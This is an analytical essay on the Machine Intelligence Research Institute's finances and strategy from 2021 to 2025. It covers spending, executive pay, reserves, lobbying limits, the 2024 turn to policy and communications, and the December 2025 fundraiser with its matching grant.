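MIRI (2024) dates the start of its research cuts to late 2020 and 2021, and says it re-evaluated its strategy in 2021 and 2022. From November 2021, MIRI published long written discussions in which Yudkowsky, Soares and others debated alignment with outside researchers, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. These required little besides staff time and publicly explained why MIRI's leaders had become so pessimistic. MIRI turned towards public communication and policy research in 2023, and spent much of 2024 hiring and training people for that work.

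The audited accounts divide spending by purpose, shown here in millions of dollars. The totals for 2022 and 2023 are slightly higher than those on the tax returns because they include the value of donated office space.

| Purpose | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.58 | 5.10 | 3.25 |
| Outreach | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Management and general | 1.45 | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| Fundraising | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
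| Total | 5.36 | 7.10 | 6.48 |

Research spending rose by 42% in 2023. That year, MIRI paid research contractors $932,000. It also spent $993,000 that donors had restricted to particular purposes, so some of the increase may have gone to projects such as AI Impacts rather than to MIRI's own research.

By contrast, the 2024 research figure includes policy work. MIRI named three research publications on its tax return for that year. Two were about what tests of AI systems can do for safety and regulation, and the third was about how countries could verify agreements on AI development. MIRI's spending on alignment research therefore probably fell by more than the total for research.

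MIRI's outreach spending grew ninefold in two years. In 2023 it included a $200,000 grant to the Center for AI Policy, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The grant was about a fifth of that year's total. MIRI's other public work in 2023 included an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* and participation in a US Senate forum on AI.

MIRI also took on longer commitments. It had used donated office space in 2023, but in 2024 it spent $282,000 improving leased offices and owed $1.25 million in future rent, due by 2027. It employed 28 people at some point in 2024, and salaries made up two-thirds of its spending.

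### Executive pay

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, from $188,233 to $573,477, and reached $599,970 in 2024. That was 9% of MIRI's spending and slightly more than all the contributions MIRI received that year. Between 2022 and 2024, pay also rose for Soares, from $166,575 to $236,614, and for Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive, from $146,510 to $241,531.

Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer, earned this much at MIRI before Yudkowsky did. In 2021, MIRI paid Kmett $599,902 and Yudkowsky $166,490.

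MIRI's total salary bill rose by only about 4% in 2024, although ProPublica's page shows executive compensation rising 139%, from $1.31 million in 2023 to $3.13 million in 2024. "Other salaries" fell by $1.64 million in the same year, probably because MIRI moved a number of ordinary employees into the executive category.

People argued about the salaries in comments on an EA Forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu first published by the AI company Mechanize. One critic wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares announced that AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction, donations to MIRI would probably stop and both men would lose their jobs. Another commenter thought that someone as worried about AI as Yudkowsky should give most of such a salary to efforts to reduce the danger. A third was mainly concerned that the salary would damage his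 credibility with people who might otherwise support work on AI safety.

Defenders compared the salaries with those elsewhere in AI. One pointed out that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, advertised up to $450,000 for a senior post, and that OpenAI paid researchers in a comparable field several hundred thousand dollars plus shares. Soares's pay looks modest next to these figures, but Yudkowsky's was well above METR's range.

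One commenter believed that a donor had asked MIRI to pay Yudkowsky enough that he could afford to change his mind about AI. The commenter corrected this after Yudkowsky described a separate, one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had not gone through MIRI. Yudkowsky understood that the gift was partly meant to give him savings to fall back on. If it made him financially secure, he had less reason to exaggerate the danger of AI to protect his salary. But the gift does not explain why MIRI raised his salary.

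Yudkowsky also replied that he had publicly changed direction twice without losing his job. Early on, he told MIRI's main funder, who had backed it to push ahead with building AI, that he no longer agreed with that plan. In the early 2020s, he announced that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time. These changes are good evidence that he will abandon a project that donors have paid for. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if he decided AI was less dangerous, which was the critic's question, because both times he was telling donors that it was more dangerous than they might have thought.

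According to MIRI's 2024 tax return, the board received reports comparing salaries across the industry, then discussed and voted on officers' and directors' pay. People with a conflict of interest took no part in the discussion or the vote. MIRI did not publish the comparisons or explain the large pay increase in 2023.

The board's make-up makes this more important. Three of its five voting members were independent in 2024, and the other two were evidently Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky has been listed as chair since 2023, when he replaced Edwin Evans, who was unpaid. BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *BBB Standards for Charity Accountability*, a voluntary code for American charities, allows a board of this size only one paid member, who cannot be its chair. MIRI's board met neither condition. Its conflict-of-interest rule deals with the most obvious problem, directors voting on their own pay,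 but an independent chair would give donors more assurance.

Yudkowsky's raise had little effect on how long MIRI's money would last. If his pay had stayed at its 2022 level, MIRI would have saved about $800,000 by the end of 2024, enough for five to six weeks of spending in 2025.

### Investing the reserves

In 2024, MIRI said that most of its reserves were invested in a broad range of US and foreign stocks and bonds. Its audited accounts list all of its investments as equity securities, perhaps because it held the bonds through funds.

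MIRI paid its bills mainly from cash and kept most of its investments. Its cash fell from $17.2 million at the start of 2022 to $2.2 million at the end of 2024, while its investments grew slightly, from about $12 million to $12.6 million. Investments therefore rose from about 40% to 85% of its money.

MIRI was therefore taking more risk with its reserves as they shrank. A loss in 2025 like the one in 2022 would have cost it around $2.5 million, or four months of spending. Its cash would have lasted only about fifteen weeks, so it would have had to sell some of its investments while prices were low.

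The return for taking this risk was modest. MIRI earned only about $0.8 million from interest, dividends and price changes from 2022 to 2024, because the gains of 2023 and 2024 only slightly exceeded the losses of 2022. MIRI was unlucky to have bought shares before a bad year, and might have done better over a longer period.

MIRI's handling of cash is easier to criticise. It held an average of about $11 million in cash during 2023, when US money market funds paid around 5%. At that rate, the cash alone would have earned more than $500,000, but MIRI reported only $364,000 in interest and dividends on all its money.

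### The two-year target

MIRI aimed to hold at least two years of reserves, more than it had wanted in 2019.

In 2024, MIRI said it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would also pay for communications and policy work. If too few did, it would have to change its plans drastically and scale back its ambitions. MIRI did not explain why it had chosen two years of reserves rather than one or three, but two years would give it time to find new donors before it had to dismiss people it had just hired.

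The higher target also makes sense because MIRI had lost Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants. By 2024 it had no comparable support, so it needed more of its own money to be as secure as before.

On the figures in the table, MIRI ended 2024 almost exactly on target. Well over a third of its reserves then came from the last part of the MKR gift, which the donor's terms had prevented MIRI from spending sooner. Even if MIRI had spent all its other money, it would have entered 2025 with $5.6 million, enough for about nine months of spending. But the restriction did not reduce MIRI's two-year runway at the end of 2023 or 2024, because all of the money would become available within two years.

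Under the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's standard, a charity's unrestricted net assets should not exceed three times the higher of its past year's expenses and its current year's budget. The Alliance bases this limit on research showing that donors expect charities to spend their gifts on current needs unless told otherwise. A charity that exceeds the limit can still meet the standard if it states the size of its reserves on its website and in its appeals.

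MIRI was under this limit throughout. Its unrestricted net assets were at most 2.4 times its expenses at the end of 2021, and the ratio fell to 2.3 in 2022, 1.5 in 2023 and 1.4 in 2024. Its total net assets in 2021 were 4.4 times its expenses, so MIRI would have been well over the limit that year if the donor had not restricted when it could spend the MKR gift.

A two-year target therefore meets the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's standard. But that standard is meant to stop charities from hoarding money, so meeting it does not show that a charity needs all the money it has.

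### Whether MIRI should have spent faster

MIRI's reserves are in tension with its beliefs. In 2024, it wrote that an "extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely" unless governments cooperate to suspend the most advanced AI research. If that catastrophe comes soon, any unspent money will have done nothing to prevent it. Money spent early may also do more good, since it is probably easier to influence a government before it has settled on a policy.

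Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a catastrophe makes MIRI's savings useless. If MIRI always keeps $15 million in reserve, it loses an average of $1.5 million a year to that risk, about a fifth of what it spent in 2025. This is, in effect, what it pays to insure itself against a shortage of donations. If the chance were 1%, the average loss would be about 2% of a year's spending, so an organisation with MIRI's views should be less willing to hold reserves than most charities.

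The main argument for holding reserves anyway is that they help MIRI recruit staff and take on long projects. People are more likely to leave a secure job for MIRI if it can promise to pay them for several years. Books and research programmes can take more than a year, and an organisation that might run out of money halfway through would have to choose shorter projects. Both reasons mattered in 2024, when MIRI was building two new teams and preparing a book.

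MIRI's growth up to 2019 suggests that it could hire with less than two years of reserves. But it had Open Philanthropy's support then, so the comparison is less useful for 2024.

Neither argument explains why MIRI held so much more than its target in the earlier years. At the end of 2022, it had $10.4 million more than it would spend in the next two years. Under the MKR donor's terms, MIRI could not use $5.6 million of this until 2025. It could have spent the other $4.8 million sooner and still had enough for those two years.

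The better explanation is that MIRI had no plan it thought worth the money. Spending faster on research that its leaders expected to fail would have used up the reserves without making a catastrophe less likely. MIRI could have given some of the money to groups with better ideas, but it granted only $10,000 in 2022 and $318,000 in 2023. Its leaders were pessimistic about most other alignment research too, and some donors might have objected to MIRI giving their money away. Keeping the money for a later plan was therefore reasonable in 2022, if MIRI expected to find one in time for it to matter.

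### Large gifts and the incentive to ask for less

When a charity receives a large grant, its other donations often fall, an effect economists call crowding out. Donors may decide that the charity no longer needs their help, or the charity may put less effort into fundraising.

In *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, the economists James Andreoni and A. Abigail Payne followed arts and social service organisations over time and found that government grants caused significant cuts in fundraising. They then tried to separate the two explanations in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, using data on more than 8,000 charities. They estimated crowding out at about 72%, and at about 75% in the published version. At 75%, a charity that receives a $100 grant loses $75 from other sources.

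Reduced fundraising accounted for most of this loss, from 70% to more than 100% depending on which types of charity are included. A figure above 100% means that donors would have given slightly more after the grant if the charity had kept fundraising as before.

In *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, Andreoni and Payne later used more detailed data from over 6,000 Canadian charities and found that government grants hardly changed how much individuals gave. Much of the loss in donations came from other charities giving less.

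A large gift can also attract other donations. In NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary of this research, Andreoni gives two reasons. Some projects are worthless until they have enough money to start, so nobody wants to give first, and a large gift can solve this. A large gift may also persuade other donors that a charity is good, because they assume that someone giving so much has looked into it carefully.

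These findings apply to MIRI only in part. Donors may feel they have already contributed to a government grant through their taxes, but they could not feel this about a private gift of cryptocurrency. Donors could still see that MIRI was rich and decide their money would do more good elsewhere.

The effect on fundraising applies better here, since a charity with plenty of money has less reason to ask for more, wherever the money came from. But the pause began before the cryptocurrency gifts arrived, so they may have prolonged it but did not cause it.

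MIRI recorded $135,000 in fundraising costs in 2022 and $158,000 in 2023, mostly for staff, although it ran no public campaign in either year. These costs fell to $22,000 in 2024, when it planned a fundraiser and then called it off.

The pause in fundraising cost MIRI far less than the cryptocurrency gifts had brought in. If MIRI had raised $601,000, as it did in 2019, in each of the four winters from 2021 to 2024, it would have collected about $2.4 million, or 12% of the value of the gifts. The true loss was probably smaller, because some people gave without a campaign.

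The estimate is much higher if MIRI also lost Open Philanthropy's support because of the gifts. Losing another $3.85 million a year from 2022 to 2024 would bring the total loss to about $14 million, or 70% of the gifts. This would be close to Andreoni and Payne's average and fit their finding in Canada that other charities gave less. But MIRI had also given up its main research programme, which may have been reason enough for Open Philanthropy to stop giving at that level.

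MIRI's contributions other than grants fell from $662,000 in 2022 to $174,000 in 2024, so smaller donors did not behave like those in the Canadian study. The gifts may have contributed to this fall, but so may the lack of new research and MIRI's long silence about its plans.

Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could reduce crowding out by requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. A private donor could set the same condition. The MKR donor instead limited how quickly MIRI could spend the money. This limit helped the money last until 2025 but gave MIRI no reason to keep asking other people for support.

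## 2024: a new strategy and a fundraiser planned and dropped

In 2023, MIRI found a plan that it thought was worth spending its reserves on. It would try to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the technology far better. In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, whose appointment as chief executive MIRI had announced in October, explained that MIRI would continue some of its research but that he expected policy and communications to take priority.

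### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Bourgon wrote that most researchers in the field were either working on questions that missed the main difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. AI was also advancing faster than some of MIRI's staff had expected. After OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some staff thought it more plausible that people could build an AI capable of destroying the world with few or no further advances in algorithms. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how soon AI would match people across a wide range of tasks. The median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6, partly because one researcher answered 52.

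MIRI had always known that an international halt would be hard to agree on and enforce, so it had put more hope in alignment. The public reaction to AI in 2023 made it reconsider. In March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent machine learning researchers, warned publicly about the technology. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the forum by asking them how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

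These events are good evidence that powerful people had begun to pay attention, but weak evidence that they would accept a ban. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to stop AI development later. It also hoped that early work would be useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster changed people's minds.

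MIRI did not want the halt to last forever and thought it would be a tragedy if humanity never built AI smarter than itself. Soares and Yudkowsky believed people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent, then leave the alignment problem to their smarter successors.

### The dissent in Bourgon's footnotes

One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed, and he included her objection in a footnote, introduced by the words "Lisa comments". She was almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research and was the only Lisa he thanked for her thoughts on the post.

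Thiergart agreed that communications and policy work could help in the short term. Beyond that, she thought MIRI's comparative advantage was research, and she wanted it to hire more people to do experiments. She also wanted the research to change. For example, MIRI could work out how regulators should measure whether an AI system is safe, or use its older mathematical work to develop theories that would support safety standards.

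She also disagreed with MIRI about whom to persuade. She thought the field most lacked strong technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. MIRI's plan relied more on philosophical arguments addressed to the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing the companies and building agreement among researchers than from major new regulation.

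MIRI followed part of this advice. A few months later, it launched a team for technical research on AI policy, with Thiergart as one of its first two members. But MIRI's total research spending fell by $1.85 million in 2024, so it did not give research the priority she had asked for.

Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, objected to MIRI's pessimism. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest existed, until Einstein abandoned the idea. On this view, MIRI should have wanted more people with independent ideas rather than fewer people working on the problem.

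This is a good argument against the claim that people cannot solve alignment, but it is less effective against MIRI's position that they would probably not solve it soon enough. A sudden breakthrough is always possible, but past scientific breakthroughs do not make one likely within nine years.

Another commenter worried that MIRI was overconfident and that its mistakes would discredit everyone else who wanted to pause AI. This person put the chance of a catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50% and thought that was more than enough to justify a pause. If so, MIRI could argue for a halt without persuading anyone that disaster was nearly certain. Someone replying for MIRI agreed that its message should not rest on that claim alone. Officials could confirm fairly easily that nobody had solved alignment and that experts disagreed about how to, but would find it much harder to confirm that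 a solution was generations away.

### The communications plan

MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy on 29 May, giving the objective as "Shut it down." Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote the strategy, according to MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

Duleba expected ordinary politics to turn most AI bills into ineffective compromises. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they truly understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Her main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff, followed by the people they ask for advice, especially those with experience in national security. She also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians try to please voters. Most of the material would be introductory, but MIRI would keep talking to technical experts, partly because only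 they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She rejected this advice, writing that many other groups were already making moderate demands and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also believed that audiences could tell when someone was managing them, and that a watered-down message would never lead to a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. She accepted that some people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it to things as a result.

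The plan divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as a book or website, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, which follows the news. Duleba imagined someone hearing about MIRI on a talk show, looking up its website, then following it on social media and seeing regular reminders. MIRI decided to start with the rock content and was considering a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to go with it.

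A book takes a long time to produce, so MIRI would have little to show donors at the end of 2024, even if the work was going well.

Duleba also said that MIRI would leave organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous either, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck. It hoped to find another spokesperson and was prepared to invest heavily in the right person.

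She admitted that it was hard to measure how well op-eds, podcasts and interviews worked, so MIRI tried all of them. That was a sensible start, but it would leave donors without a clear measure of success.

### New teams and a new chief executive

Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, replaced Soares, who became president. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter in April 2024 after a gap of almost two years, wrote that the leadership change coincided with the new strategy. MIRI also appointed Thiergart to manage research and Duleba to manage communications.

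The communications team had two people at the beginning of 2024, according to *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* (Howe, 2025). Rob Bensinger had done most of the communications work alone since 2014, and Duleba had joined full time in September 2023. They hired Stewart in February and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe, in late April.

Duleba called staffing the main obstacle to her plan. She wanted people who could write very well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook, and few candidates met all three conditions. According to MIRI's accounts, salaries made up 80% of its outreach spending in 2024, and the whole organisation spent $250 on advertising.

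The new research team, the Technical Governance Team, began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett. Its job was to work out the technical side of laws and policies that might keep AI safe. It planned to look for weaknesses in, and propose improvements to, responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. It would also advise policymakers and answer requests for comment from bodies such as the European Union, the United Nations and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

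MIRI wanted the team to have five to eight members by the end of the year. It later announced two more researchers, Aaron Scher and Joe Collman.

### How much MIRI could lobby

MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the legal status of most American charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but in return MIRI may not support or oppose candidates for office and may do only limited lobbying. Duleba asked readers to keep the dangers of AI in mind when they voted, but she did not name a candidate or party.

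By default, a charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a vague standard. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, it can choose a fixed spending limit instead, and MIRI has done so. Charities report their lobbying spending on the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024).

The limit on a charity's lobbying spending depends on how much it spends on its charitable work. It starts at 20% of the first $500,000, and the rate falls in steps to 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to a maximum limit of $1 million. MIRI reported $6,508,698 of such spending in 2024, so its limit was $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5% of the remaining $5,008,698, or $475,435 in total.

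The rules separate direct lobbying, which aims to influence legislators, from grassroots lobbying, which aims to influence public opinion about legislation. A charity can spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying limit on grassroots lobbying. MIRI reported the following amounts.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on all lobbying | $427,858 | $475,435 |
| Direct lobbying | $232,701 | $56,933 |
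| Limit on grassroots lobbying | $106,965 | $118,859 |
| Grassroots lobbying | $0 | $0 |
| Share of overall limit used | 54% | 12% |

MIRI reported no grassroots lobbying even though it was campaigning for a worldwide halt to AI development. A message to the public generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it takes a position on specific legislation and urges people to act on it, so publishing a book that argues governments should stop AI development doesn't use any of MIRI's lobbying allowance. Comments to government agencies about regulations don't count as lobbying either. A reader in *What is MIRI currently doing*, a LessWrong discussion, noted that MIRI had sent regulators such comments and thought they had a surprisingly large effect in the United States.

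Bourgon wrote that MIRI's legal status somewhat limited its policy work, and that MIRI worked closely with organisations that were freer to campaign. In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko, a commenter on the EA Forum, that this status limited what MIRI did in Washington. But MIRI could have spent another $418,000 on lobbying that year without reaching its spending limit, so the limit itself did not hold it back. MIRI may have been cautious about getting close to the limit, or its new staff may not have been ready to do more.

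MIRI's lobbying spending fell by three-quarters in the first full year of the new strategy. Its $200,000 grant to the Center for AI Policy may account for most of the higher 2023 figure, because charities must count money they give others for lobbying.

### What the new strategy meant for funding

MIRI had raised most of its money for alignment research. Open Philanthropy made its large 2017 grant mainly because one expert had praised a mathematical result, which was no particular reason to fund a popular book. In December 2024, MIRI said it did not know how many of its 2019 funders would support the new work.

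MIRI also saw reasons to expect more support than before. Many more people had heard of the danger, and MIRI's argument had become much easier to follow, even for donors who knew no mathematics. It argued that superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe if people built it before they were ready, so they should not build it. Few scientists were telling the public this plainly, and MIRI was in a good position to do so.

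The new work was also easier to inspect. Some donors had objected in 2019 that they could not judge research MIRI kept private. Books and interviews are public, though it is hard to tell whether they have changed a government's policy.

But a simple argument is also easier to reject. A donor who thought MIRI too pessimistic could still have paid for its alignment research, which might be useful whether the chance of catastrophe was 20% or 99%, but might not want to fund a campaign to shut down AI development everywhere. MIRI's blunt tone might also put off people who supported tighter regulation but thought moderate demands were more likely to succeed. So MIRI could gain many new supporters and still lose some of the large donors it had depended on.

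In April 2024, Stewart wrote that MIRI would raise money that year because it was growing again, and that it might run its first end-of-year fundraiser since 2019. By the end of May, Duleba had told readers that MIRI would fundraise later that year for the first time in five years.

### Why MIRI dropped the fundraiser

In December, MIRI announced that it had planned a fundraiser but decided not to run it. It expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. This met its two-year target and was more than it had usually held when it ran fundraisers.

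Earlier in the year, MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending by then. They had not, MIRI said, because it had spent less than expected in 2024 and its investments had done well.

MIRI forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, though it was very unsure how many people it would manage to hire. At the midpoint of that range, $16 million would last about 2.4 years. MIRI's estimate of "just over two years" presumably allowed for spending to grow further in 2026.

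The rise in share prices made only a small difference. MIRI reported about $830,000 in investment gains in its accounts for the year, enough to cover roughly six weeks of spending at the rate forecast for 2025. That could still have mattered because MIRI was so close to its target, but most of the improvement would have had to come from lower spending.

### Why 2024 cost more than MIRI projected

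MIRI projected in December that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024. Its Form 990 lists expenses of $6,508,701, which is $909,000 (16%) more.

MIRI is unlikely to have overspent by that much in the last few weeks of the year. It spent an average of $542,000 a month in 2024, so it would have had to spend more than double that in December. More likely, the projection left something out or relied on old figures.

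MIRI has not explained the difference, but one possible cause is that its accounts include AI Impacts, the project on the future of AI that has its own restricted fund. In 2024, MIRI released $3,066,425 from donor restrictions. Of this, $2.5 million was the yearly allowance from the MKR gift and $5,400 came from a small fund for retraining people in AI safety. The remaining $561,025 must have been spent on AI Impacts.

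If MIRI's projection covered only its own work, AI Impacts would account for 62% of the gap. MIRI would have had a good reason to leave AI Impacts out, since other people's gifts for the project paid for it without reducing MIRI's own funds.

The problem with this explanation is that, if the 2024 projection left out AI Impacts, MIRI was comparing two different kinds of figure without telling its readers. Just before giving the projection, MIRI wrote that its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 had ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million. Those figures match the totals for the whole organisation in ProPublica's data and the audited accounts.

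AI Impacts would also leave about $348,000 of the gap unexplained. Part of this could be unusual payments to two researchers. On top of their ordinary pay, the tax return lists "other compensation" of $222,834 for Scott Garrabrant and $132,111 for Abram Demski. No other listed employee received as much as $30,000 in that category. Together the two amounts come to about $355,000, more than MIRI spent on benefits for its entire staff, so they were probably not all benefits. They may have been fees for contract work, since MIRI lists its Canadian finance chief's fees in the same column. A projection based on payroll might have missed them, but the close match with the $348,000 could easily be a coincidence.

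MIRI also overestimated its reserves. It ended the year with $14.97 million in financial assets, about $1 million less than it had projected. Some of the shortfall may be due to MIRI rounding its forecast up, and some to a fall of about 2.5% in US share prices in December, which would have cost it around $300,000. But leaving out AI Impacts cannot explain this error, because MIRI's reserves without that project's money were even lower, at $14.8 million. MIRI probably did spend more of its own money than it had realised, or received less by the end of the year than it had hoped.

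Better figures might not have changed MIRI's decision. Its $14.97 million would still have covered about 2.2 years of spending at the rate it then forecast for 2025. But MIRI spent $7.66 million in 2025, well above its forecast, and at that rate its reserves at the end of 2024 were enough for slightly less than two years. Its earlier expectation of falling below the target was therefore about right.

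Donors could not have learned any of this at the time. MIRI's auditors completed their report on the 2024 accounts in June 2025, but MIRI said on its website that it would publish the report late that year. Even well-informed outsiders had old figures. When Roko asked in December 2024 what MIRI was doing with its money, he put its assets at about $20 million, close to the total a year earlier.

### Gifts as a signal

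MIRI told supporters that it did not urgently need money but invited them to give anyway, or at least to say what they thought of the new strategy. It said that gifts over the next few months could be especially useful because they would give it an early sign of whether it could pay for larger teams.

A gift is better evidence of support than a friendly message, because it costs the donor money. But MIRI had just told people it had enough money for two years, so they had little reason to give right away. If few gifts arrived, MIRI would not know whether its supporters disliked the new strategy or had decided that others needed the money more. It could have judged this much more clearly from a fundraiser with a goal and a closing date.

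The response was modest. MIRI received $174,000 in contributions other than grants in all of 2024, so those made in response totaled at most that much by the end of December. More may have arrived early in 2025.

### Complaints that MIRI had little to show

MIRI also posted the update on the EA Forum, where a commenter found it unusual that an end-of-year review contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year. The commenter asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk.

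A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on details and said that much of the past year's effort had gone into hiring, setting up new teams, moving to a larger office and long projects that MIRI was not ready to announce. The staff member linked to the governance team's new website and promised another post about MIRI's recent media work. They added that MIRI welcomed donations now, but that donors could reasonably wait until it made "a proper call for funds next year".

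This answer was honest, but it undercut the purpose of the update. MIRI had asked for gifts over the next few months to help it gauge future support, but one of its staff was now telling potential donors that they could wait a year. Anyone who followed that advice would have looked the same to MIRI as someone who did not want to support the new strategy.

The complaint itself was fair. MIRI named three research publications and three media appearances, including one on *PBS News Hour*, on its tax return for 2024. It could have described these in December and explained what it hoped they would achieve, but it mentioned only that papers, an introductory resource and a book were on the way. Howe's account of the communications team's year appeared the following April, and even then MIRI was not ready to discuss at least one large project it had started in 2024.

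MIRI also seems to have been unsure how strongly to describe its record. It wrote on its website that it was "well positioned" to bring its ideas to the world, but in the EA Forum version of the same sentence it claimed a "track record" of doing so. Yudkowsky's *Time* article partly supported the stronger claim, but the new teams had not yet produced much that donors could judge.

That was also the best reason to postpone the fundraiser. In December 2024, MIRI would have been asking donors to pay for a book they could not read, from a team it had mostly hired that year. If the campaign had gone badly, MIRI might have concluded that nobody wanted to fund its new strategy when donors were only waiting for results.

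The delay was risky, though, because MIRI planned to hire more communications specialists and governance researchers in 2025 and would have to commit to their salaries before it knew whether donors would pay for them. If the money did not come, MIRI would find out a year later, with larger teams to support and less time to change its plans.

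## December 2025: the first fundraiser in six years

On 1 December 2025, MIRI opened the fundraiser it had put off a year earlier. It asked for $6 million, ten times what it had raised in 2019, by the end of the year. The book it couldn't show donors in 2024 was now a bestseller, and MIRI's reserves had fallen well below two years of spending.

### How MIRI arrived at $6 million

MIRI (2025) based the fundraiser's goal on its target of holding two years of spending in reserve. Its median projection for 2026 spending was $8 million, so it wanted $16 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, which left a gap of $6 million.

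A matching grant could supply $1.6 million of the $6 million goal, so donors would have to give the other $4.4 million. MIRI also set a stretch goal of $10 million, with $8.4 million from donors. That would bring its reserves to $20 million, enough for two years of spending at $10 million a year, near the top of its projections for 2026. MIRI could then hire much faster and still meet its target.

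MIRI's $10 million in reserves would last 1.25 years at $8 million a year. In 2019, MIRI considered 1.25 years the bottom of the ideal range, so by that standard it already had enough. The entire $6 million gap came from the higher target it had adopted since.

MIRI based the goal on what it needed and gave little weight to past donations. Even in 2017, its best year, a campaign had raised only about $2.2 million before matching, half of what MIRI now wanted from donors. MIRI called the new goal ambitious and said reaching it would take a major increase in support. A shortfall would therefore be weak evidence of what donors thought of its work.

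The figures behind the goal were also uncertain. MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025, but its audited spending was 8% higher, at $7.66 million. It had underestimated its spending by more the year before. Unless higher income or investment gains made up the difference, the real gap was closer to $6.6 million. The projection for 2026 mattered even more, because every extra $1 million in the yearly budget added $2 million to the target.

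Reaching $6 million would have put MIRI on target only for the start of 2026. It would have needed another $8 million during the year to be on target at the end.

### The 2026 budget

The table shows MIRI's median projection for 2026 in millions of dollars. The last column shows its audited spending for 2024, with management and fundraising combined as operations. The 2026 figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

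| | Staff, 2026 | Other costs, 2026 | Total, 2026 | Total, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Research | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

MIRI described this as a roughly even split, but it was a large change from 2024, when half the money went to research. Outreach would now be the biggest category, at about 40%. The comparison is rough, since MIRI may have sorted its costs differently for donors than for its auditors. Most of the research money would go to the governance team. MIRI still supported only a small amount of technical alignment work, which had been its main activity until about 2022.

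Staff would cost about $5.4 million, two-thirds of the total, including $600,000 to $1 million for new employees. The new employees would account for most of the planned increase over 2025. MIRI assumed some of them would start partway through the year, so they would cost more in 2027.

The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI wanted one person to follow AI news and coordinate responses, another to manage relationships with journalists, other organisations and safety teams at AI companies, and a third to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked. MIRI had admitted in 2024 that it found it hard to judge what worked, and it had nobody assigned to the problem when it asked for money to expand the work. It didn't yet know whether it would hire one or two people or many more, partly because that depended on the fundraiser.

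It also planned to produce less new material, help other people use its existing material, and spend more time responding to events.

MIRI wanted its governance research to move from broad questions to detailed proposals that politicians could act on immediately. Its researchers had been asking whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI and what an international halt would look like. They now hoped to work out which laws a government could pass first to monitor AI chips, and what technology would make the monitoring difficult to tamper with. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers had handled most meetings with officials, and MIRI hoped to hire more people who could do this.

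### How the matching grant worked

The matching money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking process. SFF recruits evaluators, who estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how much to trust each evaluator, and software turns these judgements into recommended amounts, which he can adjust. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations totalling $34.33 million, including $1,607,000 for MIRI, the third-largest amount.

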